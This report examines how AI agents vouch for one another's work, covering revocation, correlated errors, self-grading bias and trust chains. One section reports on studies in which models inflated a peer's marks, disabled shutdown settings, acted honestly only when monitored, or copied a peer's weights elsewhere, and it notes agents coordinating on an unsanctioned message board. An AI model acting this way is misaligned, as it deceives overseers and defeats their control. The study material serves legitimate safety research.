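Software can easily apply an attestation beyond its scope. In Rodriguez's proposed scheme, a token for one task also covers every task filed beneath it, so a token for "summarise/contract" would cover "summarise/contract/indemnity". This is correct if the token grants permission, but not if it reports a 95 per cent success rate. Rodriguez acknowledges that a token doesn't prove an agent is behaviourally competent. A's software can use simple subset checks on the audience, permitted use and dates in B's attestation. For the property and conditions, it needs a list of valid inferences and should reject any inference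 not on it.

### When a reader takes it for general approval

Misuse of an attestation will probably go undeclared. For example, somebody at A's company reads the attestation and writes "C: checked by B" in the supplier register. Three months later, another department sees the entry and sends C its employment contracts. The entry doesn't include a version, conditions or an expiry date, and nobody presents the attestation again, so no software can check it and refuse the job.

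Li and Xia separate three questions: whether a statement is authentic, whether the reader's policy accepts it, and whether it is sufficient for the decision at hand. A green tick beside a valid signature shows only that the statement is authentic, but a busy reader may take it as a yes to all three. Li and Xia also stress that even an envelope meeting every requirement of their design can't establish that an agent is trustworthy in general.

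A's verifying software can make the mistake less likely. It can refuse any request that doesn't declare a purpose, and it can answer "accepted for the draft of contract 4471, until 12 October" instead of "valid". It can also log the declared purpose, as Mandato does in every log entry, so an auditor can later compare it with what the agent did. Ordinary access permissions give an auditor less to compare. A permission such as "files.read" doesn't record what the task was for, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources.

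But no verifier can tell whether the declared purpose is the real one. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could request a properly governed action for the wrong reason, or split a harmful plan into steps that each look legitimate. A manager could also still form a general opinion of C, because the hub can only stop actions it controls.

B also can't stop D from learning the result once D has a copy. D's software may refuse the attestation, but D's staff can still read "950 of 1,000" and check the signature themselves. B could partly remedy this with a designated-verifier signature, which A would be able to forge. A would trust the signature because it knows it didn't forge it, but D couldn't rule out that A had. This would protect B against D, but for the same reason A couldn't use the signature as proof before an arbitrator.

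### Withdrawal, and the delay before anyone notices

Suppose C's operator shortens C's prompt at 14:00 on 7 October. By its own terms, B's attestation is void from that moment, but A's copy looks the same as before. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, make the same point about access tokens, whose contents stay fixed once issued. B has to discover the change and then tell A.

According to Surapani and colleagues, a change to the prompt or model should trigger revocation, as should completion of the task, leaked credentials or tampering with an agent's memory. They consider it an open question how quickly partner organisations learn that an earlier claim has become invalid. B could require a fresh hardware report before each job, or a contractual promise from C's operator to announce changes. If B has neither, A could keep relying on a void attestation until it expires.

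Developers have better figures for how quickly a withdrawal spreads once issued. In the NostrAgent prototype, an agent withdraws a delegation by publishing a replacement marked "revoked", which also invalidates everything further down the chain. All three relays served the replacement within a median of 337 milliseconds, but they ran on a local test system, and a verifier working from a saved copy wouldn't see the change. A stolen key stays dangerous for longer, because after its owner replaces it, verifiers keep accepting it for a grace period, by default an hour, while the change reaches the relays.

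Agents can do a lot in a short time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that an agent performing *v* operations per unit of time, with a permission that lasts *T* units after revocation, can carry out up to *v* × *T* unauthorised operations. The paper simulates an agent that performs 100 operations per time step:

| How the permission ends | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|
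| It expires after 60 steps. | 6,000 |
| A revocation notice arrives after 5 steps. | 500 |
| It runs out after 50 uses. | 50 |

These results follow directly from the formulas and were identical in all ten runs, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how a live system would perform. They are still a good reason to limit use by count as well as by time. B's attestation covers one contract with forty clauses, so A can wrongly rely on it for at most forty summaries, however late the news arrives. A week-long attestation for all of A's contracts would set no such limit.

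Mandato refuses every call if its list of revocations is older than a set limit. If A did the same, it would avoid relying on outdated information but would have to stop work whenever B's status service was down. Rodriguez includes expiry times and a published list of revoked keys. Revoking B's key would void everything B had signed with it, so key revocation is a poor way to withdraw a single attestation.

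*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes sending each revocation straight to the software that checks requests for the other parties. Part of the reason is that, at common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice that its authority has ended. This rule concerns an agent's authority, not statements about its behaviour, so it doesn't settle who would bear the loss if A relied on an attestation that B had withdrawn.

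Withdrawal also can't undo what has already happened. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revoking access to data can block future reads but can't recall information that somebody has already received. If A's company signed the contract on 8 October because of a bad summary, it is still bound by it after B withdraws the attestation on 9 October.

In a later dispute, A and B would need to know the attestation's status when A relied on it, which may differ from its current status. Li and Xia therefore want status records to include when a change took effect. B's record should also show when B published the change. If B discovered the new prompt on 9 October and backdated the withdrawal to 7 October, A would have relied on a void attestation on 8 October with no way of knowing. Li and Xia leave the consequences to the policy that governs the decision, so A and B would have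 to agree on them before A uses the first summary.

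## Do AI models report truthfully on one another?

Suppose C's summary of clause 15 leaves out the penalty, and B signs a statement telling A that the summary is accurate. B may have misread the clause, judged C's work more leniently than it would have judged another agent's, or noticed the omission and signed anyway. A receives the same false statement in each case, but the remedies differ. If B misread the clause, A needs a better judge. If B was lenient towards C, hiding whose work it is judging might remove the bias. If B noticed the omission and signed anyway, A needs some way to find out what B knew.

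Experiments can partly separate these failures. If B marks the same summary differently depending on what it believes about the author, poor judgement can't be the whole explanation. If B's written reasoning mentions the penalty and its report doesn't, B has misreported. But B may not write down everything that influences its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove B was honest.

### Mistakes that models share

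B marks a summary by comparing it with the clause. If B's model misreads the clause in the same way as C's, B will mark the wrong summary as correct. A therefore needs to know how often B makes mistakes and whether B makes them on the same clauses as C.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on exam-style questions that both got wrong, and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two closely related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time in one dataset. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 per cent of the time, even though they have no publicly known connection. B and C may therefore misread the same clauses even if they come from different companies.

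More accurate models also shared more of their errors, possibly because good models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a plausible wrong answer. This makes it harder for A to find a B that is both accurate and independent of C.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is closer to the contract review. When several models failed a question in this benchmark, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, often because one wrong option looked attractive. Similarly, if buyers usually indemnify suppliers in a certain type of contract, a model may misread a clause in which the supplier indemnifies the buyer as the usual one.

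A could ask for a measurement of how far B's and C's mistakes overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses one called correlated wrong-answer agreement. Each model answers every question several times, and the researchers pair each answer from one model with each answer from the other:

agreement = (pairs in which both are wrong with the same answer) ÷ (pairs in which at least one is wrong)

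They compare the result with what they would expect if the models failed independently. If B and C are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of pairs of answers, and at least one would be wrong in 9.75 per cent. Both would then be wrong in about 2.6 per cent of the pairs that contain an error, and would give the same wrong answer in even fewer.

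Shared misreadings can greatly distort an attestation. Suppose C gets 50 of 1,000 clauses wrong and B approves any summary that repeats its own misreading. If B shares half of C's misreadings, it will miss 25 errors and honestly report that C got 975 clauses right. A would then think C's error rate was 2.5% instead of 5%. B can avoid this problem by using test clauses with answers checked by a lawyer, but if B's own model wrote the answer key, the key may contain the same mistakes.

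These studies tested how models answer questions, not how they mark other models' answers. Seeing C's summary might help B notice something it would have missed, or it might lead B to repeat C's mistake. The 87 per cent figure is therefore a reason to watch for shared errors, but it can't be used to predict how many of C's mistakes B would miss.

### Asking several models to vouch

A could ask three agents to check each summary from C, and rely on it only if all three approve. This helps less if the agents tend to make mistakes on the same summaries.

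In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Weak models may have outvoted strong ones on some questions. But a vote among 15 reasonably good models with independent errors would score much higher, so shared mistakes must account for a good part of the shortfall.

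*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each made predictions on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. After the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data, the correlation on the remaining 414 was 0.78. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is rough because that range comes from earlier work, presumably on other questions. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, three forecasters at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 for three at 0.2.

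Disagreement can still be useful. For 98.4 per cent of questions in the Colombian benchmark, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, so at least one was right on about nine in ten of the questions that the majority got wrong. Instead of counting votes, A could therefore send a clause to a lawyer whenever its vouching agents disagree. But agents will also disagree about many summaries that are fine, and the more agents A asks, the more false alarms it will get.

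A also has to find out which models the agents use. Three vendors may rent the same model from the same company, and A2A lets them keep this private. Their three signatures would then show that three organisations vouch for the statement, but not that three independent models checked the clause.

### How gently a model marks its own work

A could save money by asking C to assess its own summaries. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how models rate their own work by presenting the same piece of work to a model in different ways. In the baseline, the work appeared in a new conversation as a user's submission. In the other versions, the model rated the work either in the same response that contained it or in answer to a follow-up question.

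The researchers describe their sample as ten models, though they list eleven, the newest of them GPT-5. The main tasks were to:

- judge whether a software patch was correct
- rate the security risk of code, and decide whether to approve it
- rate the risk of actions on a computer, such as following a link in a scam email
- rate the risk of sending confidential documents outside the company.

Every model was more lenient towards its own work in at least some of these settings. For patches, the researchers compared the ratings with software test results. When GPT-5 saw its own patches in a new conversation, it rated a working patch above a broken one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when it rated them in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89 per cent when it rated them in the same response in which it wrote them. It raised its ratings of broken patches more than those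 of working ones.

In a new conversation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10, but it rated the same leak 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Letting a model reason for longer didn't consistently help.

The bias mostly shrank or disappeared when a model rated work that wasn't its own. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's working and broken patches with 99 per cent accuracy on the same measure, even when the conversation made the patches look like its own. This is a good reason for A to prefer B's assessment of C to C's self-assessment.

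However, the results don't show that the assessor has to be a different system. GPT-5 also reached 99 per cent on its own patches once it saw them in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of 10. The bias seems to come mainly from having just produced the work in the same conversation. C's operator could avoid much of it by having a fresh copy of C mark the summaries, although the copy would probably misread the same clauses and the operator would still want a good result.

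B may show the bias too. Suppose B chooses C, builds its analysis on C's summaries, and only then has to say in the same conversation whether the summaries are accurate. Calling them inaccurate would also count against B's own analysis. Khullar and colleagues didn't test this situation, but they did find meaningful shifts in one set of 200 computer-use scenarios, where the model had not produced the actions itself. It would be sensible for B to judge the summaries in a separate conversation, before it starts the analysis.

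The experiments used short, simple exchanges, and the researchers say it is unclear how large the effect would be in long tasks where an agent really does something harmful. The models they tested are also several generations behind the newest ones.

### Preference for related models

A model may also favour work that resembles its own, which is a separate problem from self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing, and that this ability is linked to a preference for it. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and model judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, which almost by definition includes text they generated themselves.

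Related models have learned from similar data, so they probably find each other's text predictable too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in 2025 that the preference extends to models from the same family. If B and C run on related models, C's summaries may seem clearer to B than those of a competitor that got the same facts right. Starting a new conversation wouldn't solve this, because B would still find C's wording familiar.

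A strong model may prefer its own family's answers because they really are better. Marking a summary only on whether it has the right parties, sums and deadlines helps to separate real quality from bias, because style then has less influence on the mark. B could also try several judge models from different families on the same test clauses, and check whether each one gives unusually high marks to its own family.

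### When the subject's text affects the judge

To grade C's summaries, B has to read text that C wrote. A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to assess as one sequence. Markers show where each part came from, but the model has only learned to treat the parts differently, and nothing guarantees that it will. C's text can therefore change B's verdict for reasons unrelated to the summaries' accuracy.

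This can happen without any bad intent. Khullar and colleagues cite research showing that answer length biases model judges and that reordering the answers can change their ranking. If C writes longer summaries than another agent, B may give C a higher mark even though both report the same facts.

The other party could also manipulate B through the contract. If B reads the whole contract to check C, it also reads any instruction hidden in clause 14, and the text that misled C may mislead B.

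In a related experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that encouraged unsafe programming, kept the cases where a model had followed them, and asked whether the resulting code should be approved. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the code when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. So if a hidden instruction has misled C, it makes little sense to ask C in the same conversation whether everything went well. The comparison doesn't show how well a separate reviewer would resist the planted comments.

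B can limit the influence of such text. It can write down what the summary of clause 15 should contain before it sees C's version. Ordinary code can compare dates and sums. The judge can also read clause 15 without clause 14, as long as the two don't refer to each other. But a person or a language model still has to interpret the clause, and its wording can still influence a language model.

### When a model protects another model

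In the cases so far, B could have believed everything it signed. Deliberate misreporting is harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to show that the model knew its report was false. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), the most direct study, covers eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies.

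Each model worked as a "critic" at a fictional AI company. If it did its job faithfully, the company would shut down or delete another model, its "peer". Nobody told the critic to protect the peer. There were six scenarios:

| The critic's task | What faithful work would lead to | What counted as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Write a financial report and grade the results from A to C | A grade of C because of steady losses, and then shutdown | Giving a better grade |
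| Mark 20 of the peer's answers | A failing score and shutdown | Inventing a passing score |
| Mark the answers with access to the shutdown settings | A failing score and shutdown | Switching the shutdown off |
| Mark the answers, sometimes under monitoring | A failing score and shutdown | Behaving honestly only when monitored |
| Move recent files off a server before it closes | The peer's older weights stay behind | Moving the weights anyway |
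| Delete files to free disk space | The peer's weights disappear | Saving the weights on another server |

The grading and marking tasks are close to what B does when it vouches for C, but the tasks about moving and deleting files provide little evidence about attestation.

The critic's history with the peer also varied. A record of their past work together gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Depending on the experiment, the critic found this history in a company file, found it there and was also reminded of it in its system prompt, or retrieved it from a memory summary. All eight models protected peers in some way, even uncooperative ones, but protected cooperative ones more often.

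Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, an article in *Fortune*, gives more detail on the paper's headline rate of up to 99 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent. Neither figure measures how often B would inflate C's marks, so the headline rate should not be read as a rate of false assessments.

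The published evidence on inflated marks is less precise. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash, in its written reasoning, weighed accurate scoring against protecting its peer. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons to count wrong answers as correct, and noted that this would lift its peer above the shutdown threshold. These are clear examples of misreporting because the models' reasoning connects the false marks with their purpose. But a few examples don't show how often models inflate marks, and a model can protect its peer in one of the other ways without falsifying a mark.

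By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 often openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An operator may find this inconvenient, but it is much better for A than a false attestation, because when B refuses to sign, A can tell that it has no assessment.

### The replication

*Peer preservation in LLMs* independently repeated part of the study with five of the eight models. In most scenarios it confirmed the direction of the effect, with models protecting peers more when they trusted them more, but it did not confirm the size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. The rate for Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the 99.7 per cent figure, differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also failed to reproduce their published results for Gemini 3 Flash when they ran it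 again with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model since the first run, but outsiders can't check this.

The replication covered only the kinds of misbehaviour for which the original study had reported statistically significant effects. Its main text reports 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer, but an appendix reports 100. In both studies, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, extracted the critic's scores from the transcripts. The replicators checked 50 of GPT-4.1-mini's results by hand.

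The replication reports inflated marks as a difference from a baseline instead of a simple percentage, which should remove ordinary marking mistakes. Its results also give a rough upper limit on inflated marks for one small model, OLMo-3-7B. In the final version of that model, the rates for all four kinds of misbehaviour add up to 15.1 percentage points. Copying weights accounts for 2.8 of these and behaving honestly only under monitoring for 5.0, which leaves at most 7.3 points for inflated marks, since that remainder also includes disabled shutdowns. The figure is an average over all three levels of trust, and it doesn't carry over to larger models.

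The replicators also examined Kimi models' reasoning for signs that the models knew what they were doing. In 99 per cent of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts with misbehaviour, GPT-4.1-mini judged that the model had recognised the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead. This suggests a deliberate choice more than a mistake. However, the examples the replicators discuss involve copying weights, and a model that knowingly moves a file might still be honest about a clause summary.

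More reasoning increased protection of other models in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so B's operator can't assume that a higher reasoning setting will produce more honest attestations.

### How far the results apply to real work

The scenarios are artificial, which matters a lot for the contract review, because B would rarely have reason to think that a bad mark for a clause summary would get C deleted. Kahn reports that the researchers also ran the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that companies use to build agents, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too. This answers the concern that the effect depends on laboratory software. But the threat to the peer was still invented, and these runs didn't test assessments.

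Models may also just be role-playing. They have learned from a lot of fiction in which AIs rescue each other, and a fictional company that plans to delete a trusted colleague could easily prompt such a story. The researchers list role-play as a possible explanation, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve others. Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that the practical consequences are the same whatever the cause. She is right that a false score misleads A either way, but the cause still matters for predicting how often false scores will occur, because role-play prompted by a dramatic story should be much rarer in a dull contract review.

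Prompts are another source of doubt. Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of models scheming to preserve themselves depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and that the behaviour almost vanished without such wording. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. That seems a fair answer to DeepMind's point, but the experiments did supply a history of friendship and a trust score of 9.5. Real agents might have similar records, since several designs for agent networks rely on reputation scores. If B sees C's score before marking C's work, the score could influence the mark.

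The effect does not seem to be loyalty among AIs. When *Peer preservation in LLMs* replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested were about equally protective. B might therefore be just as lenient towards a human subcontractor. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* adds that models often protect others without any explicit incentive. So even if A's contract removes B's financial reasons to lie, B might still lie to protect a subcontractor.

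Outside these experiments, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate during the July attack on Hugging Face.

B's operator could reduce the risk by not telling the marking model who C is, what history C has with B, or what would follow from a bad mark. The operator would send each clause and its summary to the model in a new conversation, and ordinary code would add up the results and sign the attestation. The experiments on self-attribution and on trusted peers both support parts of this arrangement, though none tested all of it. The arrangement would not help if B's model and C's model both misread a clause.

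## What happens when attestations are chained?

B may never have tested C. Suppose T, a testing company's agent, gave C 300 clauses from supply contracts, found no omitted liability, and attested that C leaves out a liability in fewer than one clause in 100. B reads T's attestation and signs the same claim for A. B's statement is a re-attestation, because it rests on T's attestation and not on B's own evidence. A relies on B, B relies on T, and only T has examined any of C's work.

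A chain like this can mislead A even if T and B are both honest and every signature is valid, partly because of a logical gap that appears with the first link.

### From "B says so" to "it is so"

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), developed a logic for deciding whether a computer should grant a request that reaches it through other machines. The notation also fits attestations. Let *s* be the claim that C leaves out a liability in fewer than one clause in 100. B's signed statement becomes

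B says *s*

and no rule of the logic leads from there to *s*. A needs a further premise, "B controls *s*", which Abadi and colleagues define as

(B says *s*) ⊃ *s*

The symbol ⊃ stands for "if … then", so the premise means that if B says *s*, then *s* is true. It expresses A's trust in B on this one subject. B's signature can't justify that trust, so A needs other grounds for it.

The formal meaning of "says" explains the gap. The logic assigns each agent a set of situations that fit what the agent says, and "B says *s*" holds if *s* is true in all of them. The real situation need not be in that set. If T overlooked some of C's omissions, "B says *s*" can hold even though *s* is false.

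A makes a similar assumption just to read the signature. A sees only that some key *K* signed the statement. To attribute the statement to B, A needs a certificate that *K* "speaks for" B, written *K* ⇒ B, and has to trust whoever issued the certificate on that point. Then anything *K* says counts as said by B:

(*K* ⇒ B) ⊃ ((*K* says *s*) ⊃ (B says *s*))

The "speaks for" relation is transitive, so if T spoke for B, and B spoke for a trade association, T would speak for the association. But the relation covers every subject, so it suits a key and its owner much better than it suits T and B. B can believe T about liabilities without wanting to be responsible for everything T signs.

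B has two honest ways of passing on T's claim. It can quote T:

B says (T says *s*)

A then needs to trust B to report T's words correctly, and T to be right about *s*. If B attaches T's signed attestation, A can check T's signature and no longer has to trust B's report. Alternatively, B can re-attest, which amounts to this:

- B says (T controls *s*)
- B says (T says *s*)
- Therefore, B says *s*

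The inference is valid, but all of it takes place within B's statements. A receives only the conclusion, may never learn that T exists, and has to trust B about something B has never examined.

A could also leave the choice of tester to B by accepting the premise "B controls (T controls *s*)". If B says "T controls *s*" and T says *s*, then A can conclude *s*. B doesn't need to know anything about C, as long as B is right about T. Each additional link in the chain needs another premise of this kind, which the logic doesn't supply. Abadi and colleagues considered a general rule that would have let requests pass through several machines in a group without losing rights, but they preferred to state that assumption explicitly for the groups that need it.

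### Trust in work and trust in judgement

The premise about T is a case of referral trust, the belief that an agent can judge who is reliable at a task and is honest in its recommendations. *Valuation of Trust in Open Networks* (Beth, Borcherding and Klein, 1994) calls this recommendation trust and distinguishes it from direct trust, the belief that an agent can do the task itself. Audun Jøsang's later work made the term "referral trust" common.

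Trust in an agent's work is not transitive. Suppose B uses C's summaries only to find the clauses it wants to read, and then reads those clauses itself. B has good reason to trust C, because a summary that drops an exception does B no harm. A has good reason to trust B, whose analysis is always careful. But A plans to rely on C's summaries without reading the clauses, so a dropped exception could be expensive. A would be wrong to trust C, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake.

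Under Beth and colleagues' rules, A can derive direct trust in C only if every link before the last is recommendation trust. In a chain from A through B and T to C, A has to trust B's recommendations, B has to trust T's, and T has to have direct experience of C. A can also restrict which agents may appear in the chain, which agents they may recommend, and how many links it may have.

The rules come with numbers. After *p* good experiences with C and no bad ones, the value of T's direct trust is

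1 − αᵖ

where α is the reliability that T wants C to exceed. With α = 0.99 and 300 clean trials, the value is about 0.95. Beth and colleagues interpret this as roughly the probability that C's reliability is above 99 per cent. That requires an assumption about C before the test, namely that every level of reliability was equally likely.

If A trusts T's recommendations only to degree *V*, A's trust in C is worth as much as *V* × 300 clean trials. With *V* = 0.5, that is 150 trials and a value of 0.78. If B stands between A and T, with A trusting B's recommendations and B trusting T's to degree 0.5, only 75 trials remain and the value falls to 0.53. Each doubtful referee in effect removes part of the test. This is sensibly cautious, but it treats every doubt about a referee as a shortage of evidence. If T tested C on leases, A has no test of C on supply contracts, yet this method would still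 credit A with half of one.

A also has to find out how far to trust a referee. In Beth and colleagues' formula, recommendation trust grows with the number of good experiences A has had with agents the referee recommended, minus the number of bad ones. With the parameter α set to 0.99, A needs 69 more good experiences than bad for this trust to reach 0.5. *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* (2008) describes a chicken-and-egg problem for online shoppers, who must try some recommended merchants to decide which recommenders to trust. A can likewise discover that B is a poor judge of other agents only by using some poor agents that B has vouched for.

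### How reliability falls with length

Mittal gives the standard calculation for a chain. If three agents are each right 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.85³ ≈ 61 per cent of cases. Mittal adds that independence is an idealisation. Without it, A can still work out that all three are right in between 55 and 85 per cent of cases. The lower limit applies if no two agents are ever wrong at once, because their 15 per cent error rates then add up to 45 per cent. The upper limit applies if they are always wrong together.

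| Links, each right 85 per cent of the time | Errors overlap as little as possible | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 per cent | 85 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 2 | 70 per cent | 72 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 3 | 55 per cent | 61 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 5 | 25 per cent | 44 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 7 | 0 per cent | 32 per cent | 85 per cent |

Since language models often make the same mistakes, the true figure for three links is probably between 61 and 85 per cent. Shared errors raise the figure by concentrating the failures in fewer cases, but nobody further along the chain is likely to notice those failures.

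Mittal's example concerns agents that pass on work, where an error at any link can spoil the result. In a chain of attestations, C can still be good even if T tests it carelessly. So the chance that C is good may be higher than 61 per cent, which is the chance that every statement in the chain is correct.

The 85 per cent must also be the share of T's favourable attestations that are true, because A sees only those. Suppose instead that T judges 85 per cent of good agents and 85 per cent of bad agents correctly, but only one agent in five is good. Of every 100 agents, T then approves 17 good ones and 12 bad ones, so only about 59 per cent of its favourable attestations are true.

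### Combining several chains into a score

If several agents vouch for C, A has to combine what they say. In the NostrAgent prototype, each attestation carries a weight between 0 and 1 for the vouching agent's confidence. A verifier follows every path of attestations that leads to C from agents its operator already trusts. Larsen and Moghaddam then calculate

score = 1 − Π (1 − *d*ᴸ × *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ᴸ)

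The symbol Π means that the bracketed terms for all the paths are multiplied together, *L* is the number of links in a path, and the *w*s are the weights along it. The factor *d*, 0.5 by default, makes longer paths count for less. The prototype follows at most four links and ignores paths that contribute less than 0.01.

Suppose A gives B a weight of 0.9 and B gives C a weight of 0.8. This path contributes 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18, which is C's score if there is no other path. If A also gives two other agents a weight of 0.9, and each gives C a weight of 0.8, C's score rises to 1 − (1 − 0.18)³ ≈ 0.45. C would get about the same score from a single direct attestation from A with a weight of 0.9.

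But all three agents may have read T's attestation and tested nothing themselves. In that case, A has evidence from only one test of C, so the score should have stayed at 0.18. If T's test was faulty, all three are wrong. NostrAgent's public graph shows who vouches for whom but not on what grounds, so A can't tell whether the three agents relied on three tests or one.

Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that the formula counts shared support more than once, which always raises the score. They calculate that the error is at most 1/16, or about 0.06, when two two-link paths share a link. In the example the error is 0.27, because the bound covers only links in the graph, and T's test isn't in the graph. They haven't measured the error in practice. NostrAgent accepts only positive attestations, to prevent agents from attacking their competitors' scores. If T discovered that C leaves out liabilities,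 it could withdraw its support but not publish a warning.

Inventing agents is another way to add paths. In one of Larsen and Moghaddam's tests, fake identities connected to the honest network by three bridges reached a score of 0.714, compared with 1.0 for honest agents. A ring of 20 fakes reached 0.998. NostrAgent's main defence is to charge 1,000 satoshis (0.00001 bitcoin) for each identity, which is one dollar at a price of 100,000 dollars per bitcoin.

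Five fake identities reached 0.48 for only 5,000 satoshis, slightly more than C gets from three second-hand attestations in the example above. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that the charge deters fakes without ruling them out, and that passing a threshold costs far less than reaching the maximum score. A could demand a higher score, but that would also exclude honest agents that few others know.

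EigenTrust, which Kamvar and colleagues proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, limits fakes differently. Each agent divides a fixed amount of trust among the agents it rates. Trust then flows through the network until the scores settle, and at every step a share of it returns to a few agents chosen in advance. Adding fakes creates no new trust, because they can only divide what honest agents send them. But fakes can accumulate trust by vouching only for each other. If the returning share is 10 per cent, a ring that does this ends up with nine times the trust that outside agents send it at each step. EigenTrust also ranks all agents on one scale, so A couldn't tell from a high score whether C reports liabilities.

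Jøsang's subjective logic replaces the single score with belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose A's opinion of B as a referee is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and B's opinion of C is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). A's derived opinion of C is then (0.72, 0.04, 0.24). It has less belief and more uncertainty than B's opinion, which correctly shows that A knows less about C than B does, not that C is worse. NostrAgent's 0.18 could mean either. To combine several such opinions, A still has to know whether they rest on separate evidence, which the three numbers don't show.

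### Circular vouching

Honest agents can produce the same illusion by accident. Suppose T tests C in June and publishes a favourable rating, and B relies on it to publish its own. When T's rating is due for renewal in August, T relies on B's rating to avoid running a new test. T and B now each vouch for C based on the other's rating.

Beth and colleagues exclude any chain that includes the same agent twice, because a loop adds no new information about who is trustworthy. Their method can do this because it records every agent in the chain. But A sees two paths, one through B and one through T, and neither includes the same agent twice. The loop is in the reasons for the ratings, so to find it A would need to know what each rating is based on and when its author last tested C.

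### What gets lost on the way to A

A claim also changes as agents retell it.

| Who signs or writes it | Statement |
|---|---|
| T | "On 1 October, with web search off, version 3.2 of C left out no liability in 300 clauses from English-language supply contracts. With 95 per cent confidence, its rate of omission on such clauses is below 1 per cent." |
| B | "C leaves out a liability in fewer than one clause in 100." |
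| An agent that relies on B | "C reports all liabilities." |
| A clerk who updates the supplier register | "C: reliable" |

An attestation tends to become broader each time it is restated, even though authority is supposed to narrow with every hand-over. The conditions are the easiest part to leave out, and each author could think their version a fair summary of the one before. A workable rule would be that a re-attestation must repeat every condition of the original unchanged and may only add new ones.

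Ordinary software could copy the conditions reliably, but mistakes are more likely if B's language model writes the new attestation from what it has read. Forough and colleagues cite an analysis of MCP which found that the model's context combines the outputs of all connected servers, with no record of which server supplied what. B's model might then attach T's result to the wrong version of C, or to the wrong agent.

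The date of the original test is also easy to lose. Suppose T tested C on 1 June and signed an attestation valid for 30 days. B relies on it on 30 June and signs a new one for another 30 days. A third agent relies on B's at the end of July and signs its own for 30 more. In late August, A receives an attestation that is less than a month old and still valid, but the test behind it is almost three months old. The real age of a chain is the age of the oldest evidence it depends on, so a re-attestation should expire no later than its source, here at the end of June. Abadi and colleagues leave timestamps and lifetimes out of their logic, so a derivation in it can be valid even though its premises are out of date.

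Agent A may never learn of a withdrawal. Suppose T withdraws its attestation after discovering that its marking program skipped the annexes. A holds a statement from B, with an address where A can check whether B has withdrawn it. That address will show no withdrawal until B notices T's and acts on it. If every agent checks its source once a day, the news can take up to a day to pass along each link.

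NostrAgent handles revocation well for delegations, because a verifier checks the whole chain back to the owner and finds any revoked link. But a verifier can't trace a re-attestation that doesn't mention its source. Even when the source is mentioned, two verifiers may get different answers, because NostrAgent's relays don't synchronise with each other. Larsen and Moghaddam concede that dishonest relays could show different events to different verifiers without anyone detecting it.

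### When every agent keeps its rules

All the attestations in a chain can be true while the work as a whole breaks a rule. Suppose each agent may shorten a contract by up to a fifth. If three agents in turn each cut a fifth, the final version is about half as long as the original (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and may have lost a penalty clause. Each agent can still truthfully attest that it stayed within the limit.

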